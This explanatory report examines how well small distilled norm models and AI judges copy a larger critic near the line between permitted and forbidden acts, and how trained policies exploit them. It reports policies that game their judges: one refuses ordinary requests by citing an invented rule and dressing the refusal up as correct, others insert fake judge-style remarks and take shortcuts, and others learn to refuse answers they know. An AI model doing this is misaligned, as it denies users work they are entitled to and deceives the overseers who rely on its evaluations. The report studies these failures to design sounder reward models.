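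The problem was hard to predict from the reward model's test results. On new pairs of messages, the model predicted people's preferences 77% to 83% of the time, and its leak labels were similarly accurate. The Qwen3-8B agent wrote more messages without either fault (25.7%, compared with 18.4%) when trained with a much cruder reward, which searched messages for lists of required and forbidden strings. However, that reward came with its own training data.

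Training the reward model was still worthwhile. When Tamber and colleagues used the untrained model as the reward without any annotations, the agents got worse. The judge with annotations also needs human-annotated responses to the same task, which can't be collected in advance for new text-game scenes. For those scenes, a developer has to rely on a model that generalises from its labels, and the labels should cover excessive caution as well as violations. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to take any key, whether it would be borrowing or stealing it, will look like a success.

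## How much accuracy is lost near the line between permitted and forbidden?

A distilled norm model can agree with its critic on more than 96% of steps and still be wrong about most of the steps it flags, because most steps are easy and almost any classifier gets them right. Cases near the norm boundary are harder to learn. Their verdicts depend on context that the small model may not receive, and they are rare in the training data. The critic is also inconsistent on these cases, so some of their labels are close to random.

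Mujtaba and colleagues' average accuracy of 88.8% also doesn't separate obvious cases from difficult ones. Few studies have directly measured distilled norm models near the boundary, so the best evidence comes from judges of answer quality and safety, and from models of everyday morality.

### How an average hides the loss

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 10,000 steps, and the critic flags 200 of them as violations. Near the norm boundary there are 1,000 steps, including 100 of the flagged ones. The distilled model agrees with the critic on 75% of the steps near the boundary and 99% of the rest, and these rates are the same for flagged and unflagged steps.

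| | Near the boundary | Elsewhere | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Same verdict from both | 750 | 8,910 | 9,660 |
| Flagged by the critic | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged by both | 75 | 99 | 174 |
| Flagged by the distilled model only | 225 | 89 | 314 |

Near the boundary, only a quarter of the distilled model's flags match the critic's, compared with 36% (174 of 488) overall. The model catches 87% of the steps the critic flags (174 of 200) and agrees with the critic on 96.6% of all steps. But a model that never flagged anything would agree on 98%, so average agreement would rank it above the distilled model.

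The low share of correct flags comes mostly from the rarity of violations. If the same 340 disagreements were spread evenly over all steps, 37% of the flags would be correct, only slightly more than in the example. But recall would rise to 96.6%, and the false flags would be scattered randomly across ordinary actions. In the example, 225 of the 314 false flags fall on the boundary, where permitted acts such as borrowing a key look most like violations. A policy trained on these flags could learn to stop borrowing even when it is permitted.

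A random test sample is unlikely to reveal the problem. About 50 of 500 random steps would lie near the boundary, and the critic would have flagged only about five of those. A developer needs about 290 steps near the boundary, or some 2,900 random steps, to estimate an agreement rate of 75% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Looking for boundary cases deliberately takes less effort than relying on a random sample.

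### The critic wavers there too

A developer can find many boundary cases by checking where the critic's verdict is unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four language models who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. They had another model rewrite each story in 11 ways that kept the central conflict, then counted how often the verdict changed. The four models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the frontier.

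Across all the rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts changed, but the rate depended heavily on the original verdict. Verdicts that blamed only the other person changed 8.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% for those that blamed both sides and 54.0% for those that blamed no one, although the paper also gives 30.2% for that last group in another passage.

In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him, although his actions were the same.

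Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps predict which verdicts are this fragile. van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 answers per story for 200 stories and fitted a curve to predict how often verdicts changed under rewriting from the spread of those answers. When a model's answers were almost unanimous, the predicted rate was 15% to 25%, depending on the model. The rate rose to 35% to 55% when the spread was equivalent to a split of about nine to five between two verdicts.

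The critic's boundary between permitted and forbidden also depends on the prompt. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited stories. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5%. These figures come from 100 stories chosen to give equal numbers of each main verdict, so they overrepresent ambiguous conflicts. Still, a developer who tests a distilled model should query the critic with the same prompt that produced the training labels. Otherwise, the test would count changes in the critic's verdicts as errors by the distilled model.

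Retelling a story in the third person also changed verdicts, in 27.3% of cases. In a text game, "you take the key" and "the player takes the key" might therefore get different labels, so the developer should use one form throughout.

Reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, were not clearly more consistent. Changing the prompt altered 19.4% of their verdicts. But their reasoning helps identify difficult cases. Verdicts matched across the three prompts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried 37.9% of the time when a model reconsidered its conclusion under all three, compared with 76.2% when it never reconsidered.

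### Agreement within bands of confidence

To measure the loss, a developer can sort test steps by the critic's probability of a violation, T, and calculate agreement separately in each band, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.3, and so on up to 1. T can come from token probabilities or from the share of repeated answers that call the step a violation. If w_b is the share of ordinary steps in band b and a_b is the agreement there, overall agreement is

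A = Σ w_b·a_b

In the invented example, the average is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 99% = 96.6%. A developer can test as many steps as needed in the narrow middle bands, then use the weights w_b to recover the average.

Agreement in the middle bands should be judged against the highest score possible there. If T is 0.6 and the critic's answers are sampled randomly, two of its own answers will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A distilled model that always gives the likelier verdict will match a single answer 60% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing how the sampling will turn out. Similarly, 75% agreement would be a perfect score in a band where T is 0.75. The developer can avoid this ceiling by comparing the distilled model with the majority of several answers, or with T itself.

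Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made a coarser version of this measurement in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They tested JudgeLM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's judgments of which of two answers is better. They split each test set in half by JudgeLM's confidence, measured by how concentrated its output probabilities were. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

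| Test | All cases | More confident half | Less confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of responses (SALAD-Bench) | 82.8% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| Quality, JudgeLM's own test | 82.4% | 89.4% | 75.4% |
| Quality, test from another project (PandaLM) | 68.2% | 78.0% | 58.4% |

On the less confident half, the small model chose correctly between two safety responses 70.5% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost much of its usefulness there. When Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of the safety cases with the lowest confidence on a similar measure, accuracy rose to 96.4%, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4 alone. Most of the small model's mistakes were evidently in that half.

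But the small model's confidence doesn't always show how close a step is to the norm boundary. If its input omits the loan of the key, it may be certain that taking the key is theft. Sorting steps by the critic's confidence doesn't fully solve this, because a critic that has read about the loan may be equally certain that no theft occurred. The step then lands in an outer band, where the many easy steps hide the disagreement, so finding these mistakes requires a different test.

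### Pairs that differ in one relevant detail

A developer can write two versions of a step that differ only in the fact that decides the verdict. For example, the player takes a key from a sleeping guard in both versions, but in one the guard lent the player that key yesterday. The distilled model passes the pair only if it judges both versions correctly. A model that ignores the loan gives the same verdict twice, so it is right on 50% of steps but passes no pairs. A model that is right on 75% of steps, with independent errors, passes about 56% of pairs.

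Researchers call moral judgments of this kind defeasible, because added context can overturn them. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) introduces a dataset of over 1.2 million contexts and explanations for 116,000 actions whose acceptability depends on the circumstances. It also trains a small model to generate more contexts. That model doesn't judge steps, so it couldn't supply a reward, but a developer could use it to draft test pairs and have people check the verdicts.

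Each relevant change needs an irrelevant one for comparison. van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing a sentence, altering a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one changed 7.5% of verdicts. Asking the same question again changed between 4% and 13%, depending on the model. A distilled model that changes its verdict in 10% of pairs may therefore be reacting to the new wording rather than to the loan. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) puts an unrelated event before the dilemma and joins the two with the word "Later", which makes it clearer that the event has no bearing on the choice. The same control would suit a text game.

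Small judges can fail badly when the worse answer looks better. Huang and colleagues tested judges on four sets of answer pairs like this, in which the worse answer was, for example, longer or more fluent. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77% of cases, depending on the set, while JudgeLM-7B did so in 23% to 47%, worse than guessing on all four. On ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, JudgeLM-7B scored 62.0% and GPT-4 scored 93.5%. A norm model could have a similar weakness if it learned to react to words such as "take" and "attack".

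### How well do small models copy moral judgments?

Kaleido is one of the closest examples of a small moral model trained on a language model's output. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations and label each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on context. Kaleido learned to reproduce these lists and labels. People then checked the labels on 700 values, rights and duties from situations outside the training data.

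| Model | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|
| Kaleido, 60 million parameters | 72.3% |
| Kaleido, 220 million | 86.3% |
| Kaleido, 770 million | 90.3% |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 92.0% |
| Kaleido, 11 billion | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.1% |

The 770-million-parameter model lost less than three points compared with its teacher, while the smallest model lost more than 20. These are averages, and the study doesn't break them down by difficulty. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on 20 situations they wrote to be plainly good or bad, and it never produced a value in favour of a bad act or against a good one.

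Kaleido's results on harder cases come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments also used to train MACHIAVELLI's artificial conscience. ETHICS has an ordinary test set and a harder one. On everyday morality, where guessing scores 50%, the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido fell from 71.5% on the ordinary set to 64.7% on the harder one, and ChatGPT fell from 80.3% to 68.8%. Kaleido had not trained on ETHICS and ChatGPT was not its teacher, so the gap between them doesn't measure accuracy lost in distillation. ChatGPT's drop does show that a large model can also lose accuracy on difficult cases. If a distilled model does worse near the boundary, the developer has to check the critic on the same cases before attributing the drop to distillation.

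Kaleido also seems to respond to changes in context. For the situation "Leticia kisses Marco", it classified consent as a value that could support or oppose the kiss. When the description added that Marco doesn't agree, Kaleido classified consent as opposing the kiss. When the description added instead that Marco was sick, Kaleido classified health as relevant and opposing the kiss. Sorensen and colleagues report the same behaviour for other variations, but give no success rate.

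Some of the loss near a boundary comes from a badly placed threshold and is cheap to repair. To get one verdict on an action a, Sorensen and colleagues added up the values v that Kaleido listed:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a)·V(v|a)

Here R(v|a) is how relevant a value is to the action, and V(v|a) is how far the value supports or opposes it. On a dataset of social norms, Kaleido's verdicts were right 48.2% of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer (46.7%). A simple logistic regression that adjusted the outputs to the dataset's labels raised accuracy to 63.0%. Kaleido's outputs therefore already contained useful information about these actions, but the thresholds between verdicts were in the wrong places. The adjustment closed about half the gap to Delphi, which was trained on human labels and scored 78.0%. On two datasets with only two verdicts and no neutral category, the adjustment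 raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

### Accuracy outside the training data

Huang and colleagues found that JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained to copy GPT-4's judgments, nearly matched GPT-4 on JudgeLM's own test, with 82.4% against 84.2%, but fell further behind on other tests. It scored 68.2% against GPT-4's 75.8% on the PandaLM test, and 48.7% against 66.9% on conversations with several turns, a format it had not trained on. They conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into narrow classifiers. These small judges date from 2023, and newer base models may cope better, but a norm model faces the same risk when its policy enters a part of the game that the labels didn't cover.

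A second small model is a poor check on the first if both learned from the same labels. Huang and colleagues trained three models of different designs on JudgeLM's data and compared their verdicts using F1, a score that reaches 100 when two sets of verdicts match completely. The three models scored 83 to 85 against one another but only 64 or 65 against GPT-4, so they had apparently learned many of the same mistakes.

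A larger model can help more than a larger set of labels. In *JudgeLM* (2023), Zhu, Wang and Wang trained models of three sizes on 3,500 to 100,000 of GPT-4's judgments. The 33-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of test pairs after training on only 3,500 labels. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 83.7% with all 100,000 labels, which cost about $4,000 to collect. However, the larger model is much more expensive to run as a reward model.

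### Disagreement is not always a loss

A distilled model can disagree with an unreliable critic without becoming less accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested whether judges chose the same answer when the two answers were shown in reverse order. GPT-4 did so for 85.8% of pairs, and their 33-billion-parameter distilled model did so for 91.4%, even though it agreed with GPT-4 on only 89.0% of verdicts. Their method included training on pairs in both orders, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were still less consistent than GPT-4, at 83.6% and 85.0%.

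Zhu and colleagues also report that the large copy scored 75.2% on the PandaLM test, which uses human labels, while GPT-4 scored 66.5%. But Huang and colleagues measured 75.8% for a later version of GPT-4 on the same test, which would erase the advantage.

*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the training reward, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, at five times the price, evaluated the results. The two gave the same verdict on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The researchers judged the stronger model wrong in 13 of the 28 disagreements and the cheaper one wrong in 15, so the cheaper judge made two more errors overall.

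This result is encouraging for judges that are cheap to run, but the task was very different from judging cases near a norm's boundary. Both judges could see the correct answer and only had to decide whether a short reply matched it. Neither judge was distilled from the other, and the analysis of their disagreements couldn't reveal mistakes they both made. When a norm model is tested, people should review some boundary cases where the distilled model and its teacher agree, as well as those where they differ.

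Reward models can inherit large errors from language models on particular kinds of norm. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), language models prompted to detect moral values in texts missed between 58% and 90% of the texts that expressed loyalty or sanctity. BERT, a small encoder fine-tuned for the task, did better overall. The language models tested are no longer current, and recognising a value in a text is a different task from judging an act.

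People sometimes disagree on a verdict. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022), which tests models on justified exceptions to moral rules, measures both their accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts and how closely their output matches the share of people who consider the act permissible. Suppose 55% of people would allow the player to take the key after the guard's ambiguous remark. A violation score of 0.45 then matches the share who wouldn't, and a score of 0.01 is far too low, but both count as the same correct verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

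### What a threshold error does to a policy

A few wrong verdicts can have a large effect if they all concern the same kind of case. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a judge of factual answers supplied the reward directly, without a distilled model. Eleven mistaken rejections led the trained model to refuse to name 98% of the capitals of former states that it had known.

At its default threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the trained models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold to about 0.98, so that the judge accepted only 35% of answers. The judge then rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, even though it gave that answer a 0.96 probability of being correct. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so a model earned more on average by abstaining whenever its answer was more likely to be rejected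 than accepted.

To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve questions about capitals of former states that the model had answered correctly. When none of the twelve were rejected, the trained model refused 31% of the former-state questions whose answers it had known. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were. In a similar test with a more lenient threshold, rejecting all twelve raised refusals from 5% to 90%. A distilled copy that differed from its grader only on those twelve would agree with it on 98.4% of the 750 training questions.

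The policy also refused between 62% and 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. The loss wasn't visible in the total number of refusals either, since models trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions and models trained with equally frequent random rejections refused 26.6.

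The model could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance prevented it from replying "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had been refusing.

A norm model with a slightly low threshold could penalise permitted acts. If it scores most cases of borrowing keys at 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5, it will penalise all of those cases, and the policy may stop borrowing altogether. The violation count would still look excellent. It is uncertain whether this happens with norms. Yue and Vance tried to test it with a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't cluster in particular categories, so the test couldn't settle the question.

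They recommend testing the judge before training on answers that are probably right, counting how many it rejects for each kind of question, and checking refusals by kind after training. For a norm model, the developer would collect permitted steps of several kinds, such as borrowing, accepting gifts and self-defence, and count how many of each kind the model wrongly flags. After training, the developer would check how often the policy still takes each kind of step when it has a good reason to.

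## Is the distilled model easier for the policy to exploit than the critic?

The distilled model is probably easier to exploit, at least if it is a small classifier that gives verdicts without reasoning. The policy can exploit both the mistakes the distilled model inherited from the critic and the new ones it makes, and training pushes the policy towards whichever mistakes give the most reward. But policies also learn to exploit prompted critics, and some exploits that work on the critic may fail on the distilled model. The evidence is indirect, because the relevant experiments measured answer quality, mathematical correctness or human preference rather than norms.

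### How a rare error becomes a common one

Let D(x) be the share of the labelled steps that are of kind x, and π(x) the share of the policy's current steps that are of that kind. Let e(x) be 1 if the distilled model and the critic disagree about x, and 0 if they agree. The copying error on the policy's steps is then

Σ π(x)·e(x) = Σ [π(x)/D(x)]·D(x)·e(x) ≤ M·Σ D(x)·e(x)

where M is the largest value of the density ratio π(x)/D(x). The last sum is the copying error on the labelled data, so the copying error under the policy is at most M times as large. A fault that covers 0.1% of labelled steps can reach 30% of the policy's steps if the policy takes those steps 300 times as often. A test on the labelled data would have shown 99.9% agreement.

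The bound gives no protection for steps that never occur in the labelled data. If no earlier agent lied to the guard, D is zero for lying and the ratio has no upper limit.

Training the policy also makes the small model's lenient errors more common in the policy's steps, and its strict errors harder to detect. Suppose the game accepts both "take key" and "relieve guard of key", and the critic scores each at 0.9. The small model was trained on few examples of the longer command and scores it at 0.1. With a graded penalty and λ = 5, taking the key is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 points, doing the favour is worth 6, and relieving the guard of the key is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the agent learns to use the longer command. If the small model had instead wrongly scored the favour at 0.9, the favour would be worth only 1.5. The agent would stop doing it, and the error would no longer appear in the policy's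 steps.

The policy has to encounter a mistake before it can exploit it, but a fault in 0.1% of steps would come up about 770 times in the 770,000 reward computations that *PAIR* describes, even if the policy never changed. The mistake also has to be repeatable, because scattered random errors earn no extra reward on new cases, as Yue and Vance found.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process. Strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where the score depends mostly on superficial features. The survey adds that an evaluator gives the same score to behaviours that differ only in ways it can't represent.

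The policy can exploit a norm model that doesn't receive the whole history. Suppose the model's input leaves out whether the guard has lent the agent the key, so it scores both borrowing and stealing at 0.6 and the agent loses 3 points either way. Asking for the loan takes a few turns, which loses the agent another point. Stealing is then worth 7 points and borrowing 6, so the agent steals. With a critic that read the whole history and judged both cases correctly, stealing would be worth 5 points and borrowing 9.

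The same inequality applies to the critic's own mistakes if the correct verdict under the norm replaces the critic's verdict. A policy that trains directly on the critic can exploit only the critic's mistakes. Suppose a game allows 100 kinds of theft and the critic wrongly permits five. A distilled copy might inherit four of those mistakes, flag the fifth by chance, and add ten of its own, leaving fourteen kinds of theft unpunished. The policy needs only one that is profitable and easy to find, so having more of them mainly raises the chance that it finds one early.

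### Training against a copy and scoring with the original

To measure exploitation, researchers need judgments that are not used to train the policy. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the usual substitute in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one fixed reward model, the gold judge, as the truth and trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold judge.

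*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then declines. While the score is rising, a policy must diverge four times as far to double its gain. Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the proxy while keeping the policy and the amount of data fixed. The curves changed smoothly with proxy size, and larger proxies were more robust to optimisation.

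For a norm model, the critic is the gold judge and the distilled model is the proxy. If the distilled model's score keeps rising while the critic's score falls, the distilled model's error in copying the critic is growing on the policy's outputs. This design can't measure the critic's mistakes, because every verdict from the critic counts as correct.

### Larger copies only delayed the collapse

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this design with language-model judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9, mainly on how closely they followed the user's instruction and then on qualities such as accuracy and harmlessness. The study therefore measured mostly response quality and only to a small extent norms.

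Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these labels to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for scoring close to the gold judge. The reinforcement learning mostly taught them to produce well-formed answers.

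Liu and colleagues trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters as policies, each for up to 1,200 steps on instructions that the judges had not seen. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to another 1,000 instructions.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the top score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the gold judge rose and then collapsed. This happened with judges of every size, but with larger judges the scores peaked higher and collapsed later.

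A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from its starting behaviour, didn't prevent exploitation either. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policies exploited the judge similarly with all four.

Such a penalty limits exploits and genuine improvements alike. For a single choice between two options, with a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original odds of an option by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is its advantage in reward. To grow from 0.1% of choices to 30%, an exploit needs its odds multiplied by about 428, so Δ must be about six times β. If β is as large as Δ, the exploit reaches only 0.27%, but so would a genuine improvement that started at 0.1% with the same advantage in reward.

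### A copy whose exploits also fooled the original

The policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also earned nearly the highest possible scores from their training judges, but their scores from the gold judge kept rising too. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000, then much faster.

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to deceive both judges. It declined ordinary requests, cited an invented rule as the reason, and added text that presented the refusal as correct. All of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected did this. The gold judge's prompt already told it to mark down responses written to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times, including with rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to catch it.

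The outputs also scored well with a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model, above Gemini 2.5. The policies based on the two other models didn't do as well there. These judges all date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

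A developer who used the critic to audit its copy would have missed this, because both models' scores rose and there was no sign of a growing copying error. The copy had inherited the error from the critic, and the policy found it by training on the copy, without ever receiving a reward from the critic.

### Agreement didn't predict the outcome

The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did. Their agreement was 87.8 and 85.9 respectively, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, which corrects for chance and takes account of how far apart two scores are. But the gold judge's scores collapsed for policies trained on the larger judge and were high for policies trained on the smaller one.

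The table shows how little the measure predicted across Liu and colleagues' experiments.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's marking criteria | 89.7 | Similar pattern |
| 4B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deception |
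| 8B, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Similar to judges without reasoning |
| 8B, reasons but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar to judges without reasoning |
| 8B, trained on medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 8B, trained on short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe exploitation than with medium-length reasoning |

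Three of these judges scored within 0.1 of each other on the agreement test (85.9, 86.0 and 86.0), but the policies trained with them turned out quite different. The test used 738 examples from the same source as the judges' training data, so it measured copying error under D, while the results of training depended on copying error under π.

Copying the gold judge's reasoning seems to have mattered more than reasoning alone. A judge trained to reason like the gold judge may generalize to unfamiliar outputs in much the same way, leaving the policy fewer errors to exploit that are unique to the copy. The judge's size also mattered. A 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge led to less severe exploitation than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained with it also scored worse under the gold judge as training went on.

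Reasoning removes most of the speed that makes a distilled judge attractive. The 8-billion-parameter judge with long reasoning wrote an average of 982 tokens before each score. Liu and colleagues set aside 32 Nvidia A100 GPUs to run the reasoning judges, as many as they used to train the policy. A full run took about 120 hours, so the rewards alone took about 3,840 GPU-hours.

The paper doesn't report a policy trained with gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge, as its reward model. The closest comparison is a policy trained with an unmodified Qwen3-4B judge that reasoned. That judge's scores rose quickly, while the gold judge's rose only a little. The experiment shows that policies exploit distilled judges, but not whether they would have exploited the gold judge more slowly.

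### Policies exploit prompted critics too

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy directly on a prompted judge's verdicts, without distillation. The policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the task was competition mathematics. The judge saw a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, so the researchers could check its verdicts against that answer.

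The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy rose only briefly, to a peak of 72.6% on new problems, and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones also fell. The policy had learned to use an authoritative tone, take shortcuts, declare problems flawed, and insert remarks written to look like the judge's own commentary. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

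Kenton and colleagues then added an opponent, a second role for the same policy. The opponent reads the solution and argues that it is wrong, and the judge reads both before it decides. If the solver earns a reward of r, the opponent earns 1 − r. With this debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. A policy rewarded for correct final answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

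(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The opponent could exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to cap critiques at between 50 and 150 words, which also limits how well an honest critique can explain a subtle error. They warn that the results may not carry over to questions of value, which have no definite answer for the judge to check an argument against.

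Debate might help a norm critic, because an opponent could point out, for example, that the guard never offered the key. A small encoder that reads one description and one action couldn't make much use of such an argument. The critic may therefore have defences that the distilled model lacks, although they would require more computation for each verdict.

### Does the gap matter, or only the judge?

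Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". When they weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. Brown-Cohen and Kenton go further in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suggesting that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to the training process to prevent it.

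If the gap in capability between the policy and the judge matters, distillation is risky whenever the policy is a capable language model, because replacing a large critic with a small classifier weakens the judge but not the policy. The risk would be lower for a small game-playing network that can do little more than choose from a list.

Wang (2026), who is not the author of the grid-world experiments, doubts in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that the gap is what matters. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Each policy's reward came from a prompted judge that answered yes or no in a single token without seeing the correct answer. None of the judges was distilled, but a judge that answers in one token without reasoning works similarly to a small classifier.

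To measure how far a policy had fooled its judge, Wang used

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. The result is the proportion of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge would now accept. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% later, so h is roughly 0.595/0.735, or 0.81. (The table shows 0.82 because Wang averaged over runs before rounding.)

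| Judge of the 0.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted at steps 101–150 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were much harder to fool. But three judges of nearly the same size from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. A developer who picks a base model for a norm classifier by size alone could do much worse than one who tests several.

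Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the policy's accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points, and in several it fell substantially. With the smallest Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy improved by about five points, so the judges had limited its gains. The smaller policy showed no clear improvement even then.

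To separate the two explanations, Wang compared combinations with different size gaps between judge and policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge was about six times the size of the smaller policy, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was about five times the size of the larger one. If the gap determined how quickly a policy reached h = 0.5, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one. Instead, it reached that level about 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of combinations gave a similar result.

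Before training, Wang also measured how well each judge separated right answers from wrong ones, as the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher probability ended up less fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the gap was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

This is evidence against the strongest version of the gap claim, but it provides little evidence about the case Kenton and colleagues had in mind, because only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did. With 12 combinations and two to four runs of each, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the gap. Weakening a judge also widens the gap, so Kenton and colleagues' test fits both explanations. Gao and colleagues provide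 a little more evidence for Wang's side. Their policy with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxies about as much as the one with 1.2 billion, although they mention unpublished results that pointed the other way.

These explanations have different implications for a developer moving to a more capable policy. If the gap between judge and policy matters, a norm model that was safe for the old policy may not be safe for the new one, but if only the judge matters, the old tests still apply. It is safer to assume that the gap matters until someone tests policies of different sizes against a judge that is clearly weaker than they are.

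Wang's correlation may differ from Liu and colleagues' finding that agreement predicted little because the two studies made different comparisons. Wang compared judges with the correct answers and included both very poor and fairly good judges. Liu and colleagues compared judges with the model those judges had learned from, and most scored between 85 and 90. A test may distinguish bad judges from decent ones without reliably ranking the decent ones. Wang also notes that other researchers found accurate mathematics checkers to be exploitable, especially after fine-tuning, and limits the conclusion to prompted judges. Distillation is a form of fine-tuning, so a distilled model may not resist exploitation as well as a prompted one with the same test score.

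### Could a copy be harder to exploit?

A distilled model can be more consistent than the critic it learned from. Zhu and colleagues' largest distilled judge gave the same verdict more often than GPT-4 did when the order of the two answers was swapped. An agent that writes its own messages could learn which phrasing makes a critic lenient, since the moral verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study changed when only the storyteller's closing sentence changed. A distilled model trained on many wordings of each step, all with the same label, might ignore the phrasing.

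Consistency alone doesn't protect a reward model from exploitation. If a critic flags a borderline theft at random six times out of ten, the agent receives 60% of the penalty on average, and repeating the theft doesn't lower that average. If a distilled copy always misses the same theft, the agent never receives a penalty, and the policy can rely on that mistake.

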